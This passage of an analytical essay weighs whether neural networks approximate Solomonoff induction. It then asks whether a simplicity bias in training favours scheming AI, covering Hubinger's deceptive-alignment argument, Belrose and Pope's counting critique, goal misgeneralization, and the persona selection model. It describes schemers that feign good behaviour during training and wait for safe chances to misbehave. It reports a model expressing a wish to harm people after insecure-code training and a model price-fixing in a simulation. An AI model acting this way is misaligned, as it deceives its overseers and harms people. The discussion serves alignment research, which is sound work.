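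In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated training data by running random programs. If the programs are chosen by coin tosses, their outputs follow the Solomonoff prior, so a perfect learner with unlimited such data would become a Solomonoff predictor. To make the data computable, they stopped each program after 1,000 steps, limited it to 200 memory cells and cut its output at 256 symbols. They wrote the programs in BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions for moving through memory, changing a value, jumping and printing.

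Most random programs do nothing of interest, but drawing them from a skewed distribution gave 137 times as many interesting ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that this preserves universality under mild conditions, including that every program keeps some probability. The result is still the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, so skewing the distribution is equivalent to changing the description language.

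They compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next: plain ones, LSTMs (a type designed to remember for longer), and two kinds with an added stack or tape for storage. Each came in three sizes. They trained separate networks on three sorts of data:

| Data | Yardstick | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits | Context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian mixture for these sources | The largest transformer and LSTM matched or nearly matched it |
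| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | Accuracy and log loss on the answers | The largest transformer was clearly best |
| Random BrainPhoque programs | A loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction | Every network beat the limit, and larger ones generally did better |

Networks trained only on BrainPhoque also did somewhat better than chance on the other data. Transformers gained most on the 15 tasks, and LSTMs gained most on the random sources. But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length.

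The match with context tree weighting is good evidence that a network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture, but that mixture covers only one family of sources, not all programs. The comparison on BrainPhoque data is much weaker evidence because its upper limit is based only on the program that generated each sequence, with redundant instructions removed. The true Solomonoff mixture would include every other program that prints the same sequence, so it would also beat this limit by an unknown amount. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

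Cowsik and colleagues have since extended the method by letting the generator of random programs evolve along with the network, according to Ebtekar and colleagues. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal version of such learning, which is as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction itself. It starts with a prior over the possible universal machines and updates that prior on the data.

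### What a small average error can hide

The training argument assumes a perfect learner. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what happens if the network falls slightly short. Let η be its extra expected log loss on a whole sequence, compared with the ideal mixture, when the sequence comes from the training distribution. For a source with prior weight w, they proved that

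total expected squared error ≤ about 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

The ideal mixture has only the first term. With η at a thousandth of a bit, and weights that halve with each bit of program, the two terms are:

| Program for the source | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 | about 1 |
| 20 bits | 20 | about 1,000 |
| 30 bits | 30 | about 1.1 million |

A better proof can't remove the second term. Suppose an opening has probability 2^(-30) under the mixture, and one particular source always begins with it. Suppose also that we replace the ideal predictor's next million predictions after that opening with 50/50 guesses. This adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, but only on one sequence in a billion, so the average loss rises by less than a thousandth of a bit, even though the predictor now only guesses for a million predictions on that source.

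The extra error averaged over the training distribution, however, is only about η. Li and Teng suggest that this is why language models can do well on benchmarks and still fail badly in rare situations. If a new set of tasks gives no source more than C times its training weight, the average error is at most on the order of log C + Cη, so adding training examples of important but rare tasks improves the guarantee.

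Language models train on documents instead of the output of random programs, so their prior weights each source by its share of the text. Legal contracts, which are complicated but common, get far more weight than a simple pattern that nobody writes down. Learning to average over these sources, however well, does not by itself make a model prefer those with short programs.

### A proposed proof for ordinary training

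A stronger claim comes from Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. They argue that ordinary training, on ordinary text, already approximates the Solomonoff prior. Their proof builds programs out of a trained model:

1. Use the model and arithmetic coding to compress a string x into a code e(x), whose length is close to the model's log loss on x.
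2. Write a program that prints x and then continues it. The program contains the model, the code e(x), the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for sampling the continuation.
3. The weights no longer change after training, so build the model into the universal machine and leave it out of the program.
4. Encode the remaining parts so that no program is the beginning of another, and add up 2^(-length) over all seeds. Call the total S(x).
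5. These are some of the programs in M(x), so S(x) ≤ M(x). Lower loss means a shorter e(x) and a larger S(x), so training brings S(x) closer to M(x).

The prediction for the next token b is the ratio S(xb) ÷ S(x). This ratio equals the model's own probability for b times a factor that is the same for every token. The factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, leaving the model's own predictions. This was inevitable because S was built from the model's probabilities.

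The step that turns loss into program length doesn't count the model itself, which is most of the program. It treats the model as built into the machine, so a program for x only needs the bits that the model failed to predict. In the invented example above, a translator from this machine to an ordinary language could need 160 billion bits. The invariance theorem allows a translator that long, but the M(x) in the proof is then the prior of a machine that contains the finished model. A model from earlier in training would be built into a different machine with a different M, so falling loss doesn't bring S closer to one fixed target.

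Every program in the sum over seeds uses the same model to decode x, and the seeds affect only what comes after x, so the sum doesn't average over hypotheses either. The construction would work for any computable predictor, including a fair coin, for which e(x) is x.

The inequality also allows S to be far smaller than M. A model that has not memorized the first million digits of π needs about 3.3 bits per digit, so S for that sequence is around 2^(-3.3 million) or smaller. If a program of 1,000 bits prints the digits, M is at least 2^(-1,000). Further training on text could raise S without bringing it close to M. Even capturing half of M would not guarantee accurate predictions. If half of the weight in M belongs to programs that print a zero next and half to programs that print a one, a sum that included only the first half would predict a zero with certainty.

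Wan and Mei also used the theory to choose examples for prompts. When they chose examples on which a model had been less confident of the right answer, accuracy rose on tasks such as spam detection and news classification, especially for smaller models. But many kinds of learner would probably gain more from examples they find hard, so this result is little evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction in particular.

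### The Shannon objection

The opposite view appears in a paper first posted in January 2026, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how far one can compress data from a source with known probabilities. In his terms, the expected log loss of a model Q on text from a distribution P is

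expected log loss = entropy of P + D(P, Q)

Entropy is the loss of a perfect predictor, and D is the extra loss from using Q in place of P. Training can reduce only D, which is zero when Q equals P. The formula does not list programs or weight them by 2^(-length). If P comes from random programs, as in the BrainPhoque experiments, a perfect learner learns those weights from the data. Training with more computing power on the same objective only brings Q closer to the same P.

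Zenil and colleagues accept that the programs constructed in the proof belong to the Solomonoff mixture, but object that a rising lower limit doesn't show convergence. They also point to a 2026 version of the proof, by the same two researchers, which explicitly assumes that S is close to M, although this is what needed to be proved.

Their argument is correct about the training objective, but the title of the paper claims more. It concerns the best possible model with unlimited data and no restrictions. Real networks see limited data, so what they learn also depends on inductive bias, and the formula is silent about that. The bias towards simple functions in the Boolean experiments is an example of a preference that comes from the network and not from the loss. Zenil and colleagues allow for this, since they say that a network could learn an approximate form of universal prediction internally.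 ("Lossy" is also only half right. One can't recover all the training text from the weights, but a model combined with arithmetic coding loses nothing.)

Compression is a weak test of whether a language model approximates Solomonoff induction, because a predictor can exploit repetition and common phrases without finding the rule that produced the data. One proposed test compares sequences that ordinary compressors shrink equally well but whose shortest programs differ in length, to see whether a model's predictions follow the compressed size or the length of the shortest program.

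Their own small experiment is less telling. They chose 48 binary sequences generated by rules from a known set of 11,250, gave each method 16 bits and had it predict the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. A mixture of the rules that fit the 16 bits, weighted by program length, got 65%, but it had a list of rules that included the right one, and the transformer didn't. Weighting all the fitting rules equally got 75%, so the preference for short programs doesn't explain the mixture's advantage.

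Length weights can also be added from outside the model. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (Barber, Young and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to propose six rules for each of a set of small grid puzzles, then multiplies each rule's accuracy by a simplicity score that falls linearly from 1 for the shortest text to 0 for the longest. The longest rule therefore gets no weight even if it is the only one that fits, whereas Solomonoff's length weights never reach zero. Because the simplicity score is imposed on GPT-4's rules, the results don't measure whether GPT-4 itself favors shorter ones.

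### Accessible programs in place of short ones

Building a trained model into the universal machine is less objectionable if one says openly that simplicity is relative to existing information. The accessibility proposal of Ebtekar and colleagues does this by putting that information on a tape. They imagine an AI program with a command line, whose tape holds the files on its computer and whatever it can download. A one-line command can then fetch a pretrained model with billions of weights, but no short command can retrieve next year's stock prices.

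More data doesn't always make more things accessible. Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book. For any given test, some volume lists the answers, but directions to that volume would be about as long as the answers themselves.

In symbols, let L(q) be the log loss on some data of the Solomonoff mixture that can read tape q, and L(q, p) its loss if the tape also holds the code p of a rival predictor. Their main theorem then reads

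L(q) − loss of the rival ≤ L(q) − L(q, p), up to a constant

If the mixture's loss is 10,000 bits with its own tape and 9,400 bits with the rival's code added, the rival's loss can be below 10,000 bits by at most 600 bits plus the constant.

If a language model's weights are on the tape, the mixture can run the model with a short instruction, so the mixture's loss is at most a constant above the model's. The theorem does not limit how far the model's loss can exceed the mixture's. It therefore justifies the mixture as an ideal but does not show that language models come close to it.

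Ebtekar and colleagues cite other evidence for that, but call it preliminary. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings. Narrow networks can directly encode small circuits, which are related to short programs. Jacot found that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the smallest circuit for the same function, though it's unclear whether practical training keeps that measure small. Transformers that write out intermediate reasoning also come closer to being able to run any program. None of this shows that training favours all short programs, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave that question open.

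The proposal does make step 3 more precise, because the tape's contents change as a network trains. A behaviour that needs a long description at the start of pretraining may need only a short one at the start of post-training.

### Tests on deployed models

The September 2026 revision of the Shannon paper adds direct measurements of 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Since nobody can compute the full Solomonoff mixture, the researchers defined a small class of 177,591 programs whose mixture they could compute. Each program prints a sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The simplest programs print one digit forever and take 3.58 bits. The most complex use a table to determine each digit from the previous two and take 20.43 bits, so each has about 1/117,000 of the weight of one of the simplest.

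One test uses the regret bound. The Krichevsky–Trofimov code predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a prior weight of 1/10 never needs more than log2 10, or 3.32, extra bits to encode a sequence compared with the code itself. Zenil and colleagues tested each model on sequences of 24 digits. On its worst sequence, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst model 128.

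These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of 1/10. In a Solomonoff prior, the code's weight depends on the length of its program. If that program takes 40 bits, a perfect Solomonoff predictor could trail the code by up to about 40 bits and so fail this test, but it could not fall behind without limit. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at between 7 and 13 bits behind, as a mixture might. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the Solomonoff reading, though 256 digits is still a short run.

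A second test checked whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs, whatever the weights. They could not in 80 of 91 cases, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. This is unsurprising, since a general language model has to allow for sequences outside such a small class.

The test closest to the claim about weighting programs by length measured how a model's loss rose with the length of the program that generated the sequence. On its scale, 0 matches the length-weighted mixture and 1 matches the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which ignores program length. In one family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest, but this apparent progress towards Solomonoff induction mostly disappeared when the researchers put spaces between the digits. In another family, the score rose from 0.70 to 1.63. In two families, instruction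 and reasoning training hardly changed the score, which was already between 0.06 and 0.20.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that neither trend establishes an effect of scale. The scores also depend on keeping only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaling them, which for one model meant discarding 83% of its probability. Strings of bare digits are also unusual in documents. Digits in human text appear mostly in prices, dates, telephone numbers and tables, so the predictions of models trained on that text partly reflect how people use numbers, regardless of any preference the models may have for short programs.

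## Judging whether simplicity favours hidden goals

How a model predicts strings of digits reveals little about whether it has goals, and many alignment researchers worry most about hidden goals. A scheming model behaves well in training so that it can gain power for other goals later. During training, it could give exactly the same outputs as a model that shares its developers' aims. The training data can't separate the two, so the result depends on which of them the training method favours. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that training favours the schemer. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined this and related arguments at length in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*.

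Scheming is narrower than dishonesty. For example, a language model may copy a common programming mistake even though it could write the correct code, without any further aim. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help the child, some only want to keep the child happy, and some want the company for themselves. A clever candidate who wants the company will look just like one who wants to help until the child hands over control.

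### Three models that behave the same in training

Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He compares three kinds of model that meet this standard, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, but he follows it because he is afraid of going to hell.

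In Hubinger's simplified picture, each model consists of a world model (what it knows), a planner (which finds ways to reach a goal) and the goal itself. All three models need much the same world model and planner, so the difference in length comes down to the goal. The lengths in this table are invented:

| Model | What it stores as its goal | Length of the goal, in bits | What it works out while running |
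|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal (Jesus) | A full description of what the developers want | 5,000 | How to achieve it |
| Pointer (Luther) | Directions to the part of its world model that represents what the developers want | 150 | What the directions pick out, and how to achieve it |
| Schemer (Pascal) | Any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins | 50 | That good behaviour now will bring more coins later, what the developers want, and how to achieve it |

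Someone at the talk objected that the schemer must be the most complex of the three, since it needs a goal of its own as well as an understanding of its training. Hubinger answered that the extra reasoning happens in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes for each input, so it makes the schemer slower but doesn't add to what the weights have to store.

If the developers want something more complicated, the full description gets longer, while the schemer's goal stays at 50 bits. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest model once the intended goal is complicated enough. The argument is much weaker for networks trained only to predict text, because prediction is a simple goal. Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that such networks would not scheme. Post-training on human approval gives the network a more complicated target.

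He also makes the argument by counting. There is only one Jesus, but there are several Luthers, who can point to the Bible in different ways, and a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything. This is closely related to the argument from length. Suppose that 100 bits of the weights specify the goal, and that the model behaves well in training however they are set. There are 2^100 ways to set those bits, and a description of "some schemer or other" can omit all 100.

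### What a 100-bit advantage is worth

Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about what "simplicity" means and in what sense gradient descent selects for it. The table shows how much the second question matters. The schemer's goal is 100 bits shorter than the pointer, so under the Solomonoff prior the schemer starts with 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of the pointer model.

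A network's bias may be much weaker. Suppose that the probability of a model with a description of K bits is proportional to 2^(-aK), which has the same form as the bound for random networks. If a is 0.1, an advantage of 100 bits is worth a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. The schemer's extra reasoning may then lower its probability again. If this cost is equivalent to 20 bits, the odds are:

| Slope a | Odds before the cost of reasoning | Odds after it |
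|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^100 to 1 for the schemer | 2^80 to 1 for the schemer |
| 0.2 | 2^20 to 1 for the schemer | Even |
| 0.1 | 2^10 to 1 for the schemer | 2^10 to 1 for the pointer model |

The same two goals can therefore make scheming almost certain or very unlikely, depending on the slope. The slopes that researchers have measured in small networks don't tell us which is right, because they relate a function's probability to the complexity of its outputs, while the argument for scheming depends on the length of goals inside a network. The two measures could even favour different models. A schemer's outputs are harder to compress because they include an exception for the moment when it can safely misbehave, but its program doesn't have to store that exception, since the planner computes it.

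The penalty for reasoning is just as uncertain. If the size of the network only sets a limit on computation, a schemer that fits within the limit incurs no penalty. Under Levin's Kt, a schemer that runs for twice as long incurs a penalty of one bit. The penalty could be far higher if the operations the schemer uses for its own plans are no longer available for the task. Suppose this raises its log loss by a thousandth of a bit per training example. The added loss would cancel the whole advantage of 100 bits after 100,000 examples, or after 10,000 if a is 0.1. Hubinger excludes this penalty by assuming that all three models perform perfectly in training, which is plausible only for a network with spare capacity.

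Hubinger accepts that speed counts against schemers but doubts that developers could use this. In an experiment he cites, researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate, and the smallest models that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new text. He infers that favouring fast programs makes models worse, so developers who want capable models will move away from it. But a smaller network is also shorter to write down, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of simplicity. Hubinger suggests a better test, which is to search through models from the simplest upwards instead of from the smallest. If he is right, the first model that fits the training data should also do best on new data.

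A preference for using less computation on average might still discourage deceptive reasoning, for example in a model that writes out its reasoning and keeps it short when a question is easy. Hubinger expects such a model to skip deceptive reasoning on easy questions but perhaps not on hard ones, which already need a lot of thought.

Hubinger describes developers as being some number of bits "underwater". With a set to 0.1 and no penalty for reasoning, developers in the example are 10 bits underwater, so about one training run in 1,000 would produce the pointer model instead of the schemer. They couldn't recognize that run by its behaviour, so they would have to change what training favours. Hubinger thinks a gap of 10 bits might be manageable, while a gap of 10,000 might require fundamentally different training methods. He doesn't claim to know the size of the gap.

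### How long the pointer has to be

The 100-bit difference in the example came from comparing a 150-bit pointer with a 50-bit goal. A real pointer could be much shorter, because all three models understand what their developers want and therefore already represent it in their world models. If a world model contains a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. The schemer's advantage over the pointer model would then be at most 20 bits, which is a factor of four when a = 0.1.

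Hubinger thinks the right pointer is harder to specify. "What this person says", "what the head of the company says" and "what this computer records" usually agree, and a network could learn any of them. He compares the network to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but sometimes a human. Each time a pointer turns out to be slightly wrong, training has to correct it, and the final version may be long. Hubinger expects even the reward signal to be complicated to express in the model's own concepts, which are more likely to be about people than about values in a computer's memory.

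This is a serious difficulty for a network that has to form the concept during the same training. But a language model pretrained on an enormous amount of human text may already have a concept of helping people in the way they intend, and if so, the pointer to it is short. The length of the pointer therefore depends on what the network can already access when post-training begins.

Simplicity favours scheming only if a schemer is simpler than the simplest well-behaved model, which in this example is the pointer model. The schemer's goal is 4,950 bits shorter than a complete statement of the developers' aims, but this matters less than it seems to, because training isn't limited to those two options.

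### If the route of training matters

So far the comparison has assumed the first of Hubinger's two views of training, in which the route doesn't matter. In the second, early accidents affect the final model. There is some evidence for this view, since when researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data, some copies generalized very differently from others. Hubinger also gives an argument for this second case.

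1. Early in training, the network learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In a game where the coin is always on the right, "go right" works as well as "get the coin".
2. The network's knowledge of the world also improves, and for difficult tasks this produces most of the early gains.
3. At some point, the world model contains a better account of what the developers want than the substitutes do. Performance will improve if that account starts to guide behaviour.
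4. Gradient descent could replace the substitutes with a pointer and then correct it repeatedly. Or it could extend the substitutes into long-term goals. A model that can already plan would then work out that it should behave well for now, and would immediately use everything it knows about what the developers want.

Hubinger thinks extending the substitutes is a smaller change and helps sooner. After that, the model behaves equally well in training whether its goal is about coins or stamps, so there is no longer any training pressure to correct the goal.

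This version depends mainly on the doubtful claim that each small step towards scheming improves performance, and little on the length of the goal. A model that cares about coins slightly further into the future gains nothing in training unless it also sees why good behaviour would bring it more coins. Until then, the longer-term goal may only distract it from the task. Hubinger grants that a model would have no reason to change if it learned the intended goal perfectly before it understood its training. He thinks this order is unlikely for a complicated goal, because a network would normally improve its goals and its knowledge together.

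### A count that predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) argues against the counting argument by using the same form of reasoning to reach a false conclusion, that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. A network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new data, while one that overfits can give almost any answers there, so there are far more ways to overfit.

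One example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from among them would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, yet the trained network generalized to new problems. Wider networks also usually do better, whereas counting functions would lead us to expect them to do worse, since they can represent more bad functions.

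Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data do exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who produced such networks by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded failure on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% right on the test data, where guessing would give 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. In most cases, their weights were close to those that ordinary training found.

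Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For a die, one could count the six faces or the continuous range of orientations, but if every orientation were equally likely, the die would often come to rest on a corner.

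*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the point with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and the puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on the circle is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If one picks the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3.
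- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If one picks the midpoint of the line at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

All three methods spread the probability evenly over something. The claim that most possible goals are bad likewise depends on how the goals are listed, and training may not sample evenly from that list.

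One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common because evolution favours them. To predict how often an outcome occurs, we need to know what the selection process favours. The author still thinks that counts give some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. This seems a better conclusion than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay, which gives such counts no weight.

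### Counting weight settings instead

In the discussion after the essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions gives absurd results. He said that one should count programs or weight settings instead, and that the overfitting argument then fails because a simple function can be implemented in many more ways than a complex one.

In the addition problem, suppose a network can hold any file of 20,000 bits, and a program for addition takes 500 of them. The other 19,500 bits can take any value without affecting the output, so 2^19,500 files add correctly. A file that instead stores the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits to do so. That leaves at most 6,000 bits to determine what it does on all other problems, which allows at most 2^6,000 such files. The files that add therefore outnumber those that memorize by at least 2^13,500 to 1, even though the files that add all compute the same function.

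The same example answers another of Belrose and Pope's parodies. They say an overfitted network could return the same number for every new problem, which is simpler than adding, so a preference for simplicity should also predict overfitting. But that network still has to store the 992 answers. A schemer doesn't have to store its training behaviour, because it works out how to behave from its goal and its knowledge of the world. The parody therefore refutes an argument that counts functions, but not Hubinger's comparison of goal lengths.

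Hubinger's reply doesn't supply evidence for the remaining claim, which is about real networks. It's easy to see which bits in a file are free, but for a network one would have to know what share of the weight settings that fit the training data produce schemers and what share produce well-behaved models. Belrose answered that "more weight settings produce schemers" is an empirical claim that could easily be false. Hubinger said that researchers don't yet understand the weights well enough to do the count.

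The experiments with random Boolean networks support part of his reply, since simple functions took up a disproportionate share of the weight settings, and gradient descent found them about as often as that share predicts. But the experiments used seven-bit functions, which involve no goals or reasoning about training. A more relevant experiment would train many small agents on tasks where several goals earn the same reward. Researchers could vary the lengths of the goals and the strength of the network's bias towards simplicity, then check whether the goals appear in the proportions that 2^(-aK) predicts. Some of the agents would also need to be able to reason about their own training, since otherwise the experiment would measure only the advantage of a shorter goal and not the disadvantage of scheming.

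Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version of the counting argument more compelling. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think that training avoids them. Belrose and Pope reply that one could have said the same about overfitting. They are right, but we have since seen a great many networks generalize, which gave us a reason to think that training avoids overfitting. We have no comparable record for models capable of scheming. Carlsmith's version justifies concern and further research, but we can't infer from it how likely scheming is.

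Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low, so their estimate has to rest on their positive evidence about training. They mention two biases. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with scheming.

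Both biases could make scheming harder to learn, but they also work against useful abilities. A model that writes out its reasoning can carry a chain of inferences through many steps, and a competent assistant has to respond very differently to two instructions that differ only in the word "not". If developers succeed in training models to plan and to notice small cues, they have already overcome much of the effect of these biases. The biases are therefore stronger evidence against scheming in weak models than in strong ones.

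### Whether a network has a separate goal

Hubinger's comparison assumes that one can change a model's goal without changing its world model or planner. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a "goal slot". A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its actual task, and a network usually does better when all of it specializes. On their view, a network learns many situation-dependent habits, and a "goal" is people's short description of the resulting behaviour. This is close to Dennett's view of beliefs and desires.

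They add that even an explicit goal inside a system may not direct its behaviour in the way one would expect. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many plans for an operation and uses a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With an enormous number of plans to choose from, the system would probably pick an odd one that happens to score very well, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

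The example shows that searching for a high score doesn't by itself produce a schemer. It is less convincing about systems that developers train to pursue outcomes over long periods, because the hospital's classifier judged plans only by how they resembled past ones. Some humans scheme, even though nobody has found a distinct slot for goals in the human brain. Hubinger also calls his three-part model a simplification and expects real systems to be messier.

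However, this arithmetic is weaker if a model's goals are spread through its habits, because there is then no 50-bit component to compare with a 150-bit one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result raises a similar problem, since one can move most of a policy's complexity from the goal to the planner without changing the model's behaviour. Comparing lengths would require the whole program for each model, and the 100-bit difference might be small compared with the uncertainty about the rest of each program.

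### Experiments on unintended goals

The coin game in Hubinger's argument is a real experiment. Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that an agent they had trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level had learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this.

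Simplicity is a natural explanation of the first result. Going right and finding the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward can't explain why the agent learned to go right. Going right also seems the simpler goal. But the experiment didn't measure the description length of either goal. The agent may have learned to go right because it was likely to stumble on that behaviour early, which would be an effect of the course of training rather than of simplicity.

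Reward explains the second result. Suppose, with invented figures, that "find the coin" takes 100 more bits to specify than "go right", and that going right loses one bit of performance in each level where the coin is elsewhere. If those are 2% of the levels, the better performance of "find the coin" offsets its extra length after 5,000 levels. The result is encouraging for developers, because the agent learned the intended goal even though countless strange goals would also have fitted the mixed levels.

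A schemer would be harder to correct. It would go for the coin in every training level because it knows that the developers are checking for this. Only levels in which it believes it can safely misbehave could expose it. Hubinger recommends building such traps and expects them to catch some early schemers. He warns against training a model on the cases where it fell for one, since the smallest change that fixes its behaviour may be to make it more cautious, so that it waits for a safer opportunity. The coin-game agent was nowhere near capable of scheming, so its quick correction is weak evidence about whether a schemer could be corrected in the same way.

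More recent results involve language models, but they don't isolate simplicity either. Betley and colleagues' model, for example, expressed a wish to harm people after training on insecure code. Simplicity could explain this, because for a network that already represents malice, "be malicious" may be a shorter change than "write insecure code only in reply to requests like these". But the training also directly rewarded harmful code, and that harmfulness may have spread to other situations. The intention implied by the examples also matters. The model stated its wish openly, so it wasn't hiding a goal to get through training.

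Claude Opus 4.6's price-fixing in the business simulation is even weaker evidence that it has a goal of its own, because price-fixing served the task's goal. If post-training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, the model may learn to use whatever means work, whether or not it has a goal that persists beyond the task.

Researchers could separate the explanations by taking two goals that earn exactly the same reward and changing only how easily the network can represent each one. They might first teach one group of networks the concept behind goal A and another group the concept behind goal B, then train both groups identically on the task. If simplicity relative to the network decides the outcome, each group should tend to acquire the goal whose concept it already had. If both groups acquired the same goal, something else about the task or the training route would have to explain it.

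## Judging whether simplicity favours simulated characters

A network trained on an enormous amount of human text can already simulate many characters, and specifying one of them may take fewer bits than specifying a new agent. Marks and colleagues use this argument to support the persona selection model, an account of AI assistants that they published in February 2026.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

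According to the persona selection model, pretraining gives a network a distribution over characters, and therefore over whether "the Assistant" in a dialogue might be, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence that adds weight to characters who would probably give the Assistant's reply and takes it from the others, much as Bayes' rule reweights hypotheses. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. For instance, a prompt with many examples of the Assistant granting harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant will grant any harmful request.

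Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is new. Besides Andreas, they cite the 2022 essay *Simulators* by the pseudonymous writer janus, which separated the network from the characters it simulates, and a 2023 work by Hubinger and colleagues, which treats language models as predictors that people can steer by choosing what the models condition on. They also acknowledge that post-training can teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant knows it.

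The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues shows how the updating might work. Researchers call its result, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, emergent misalignment. Suppose that the Assistant could be competent and honest, careless, or malicious, and that these characters leave an unrequested security hole in a short piece of code with probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/10 and 8/10. With these invented figures, the weights change quickly:

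| Insecure replies in training | Competent and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 7% | 93% |

One reader of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so if the model had stayed harmless, one could have said that it had learned to simulate a careless programmer. The table partly answers this objection, because carelessness is a poor explanation for a security hole in every single reply. But that answer depends on the assumption that careless programmers leave a hole in only 1 of 10 replies. If they left one in 8 of 10, as malicious programmers do, they would stay 39 times as probable as malicious ones however many examples the training contained. Even then, the probability of malice would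 rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, so the theory does predict the direction of the change. To predict its size, researchers would have to measure these probabilities in the base model before the extra training.

### Measuring a character in the network's own language

Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect post-training to reuse characters. The ability to simulate many people with different goals and circumstances is flexible, so training can direct it at almost any goal. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Finally, they expect deep learning to adapt existing mechanisms, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

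Program length makes the argument more exact. Let θ be the pretrained network. The relevant quantity is K(Assistant | θ), the number of bits needed to turn θ into a network that behaves like the Assistant. In an earlier invented example, a general account of how people think took 50,000 bits and one person's wants took another 200. The pretrained network already contains the general account, so the character needs only the other 200 bits. If a new agent needs 20,000 bits for its planner and 50 for its goal, the character's description is 19,850 bits shorter.

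This comparison assumes that the new agent needs its own planner. A network that simulates people who plan may already contain most of what planning requires, and a goal that belongs to no character could use it too. If connecting such a goal to the existing machinery takes 100 bits, the total is 150, which is less than the character's 200. Simplicity relative to the network is therefore a good reason to expect the new agent to reuse that machinery, but a weaker reason to expect it to be a character. Nobody has measured how many bits the connection takes.

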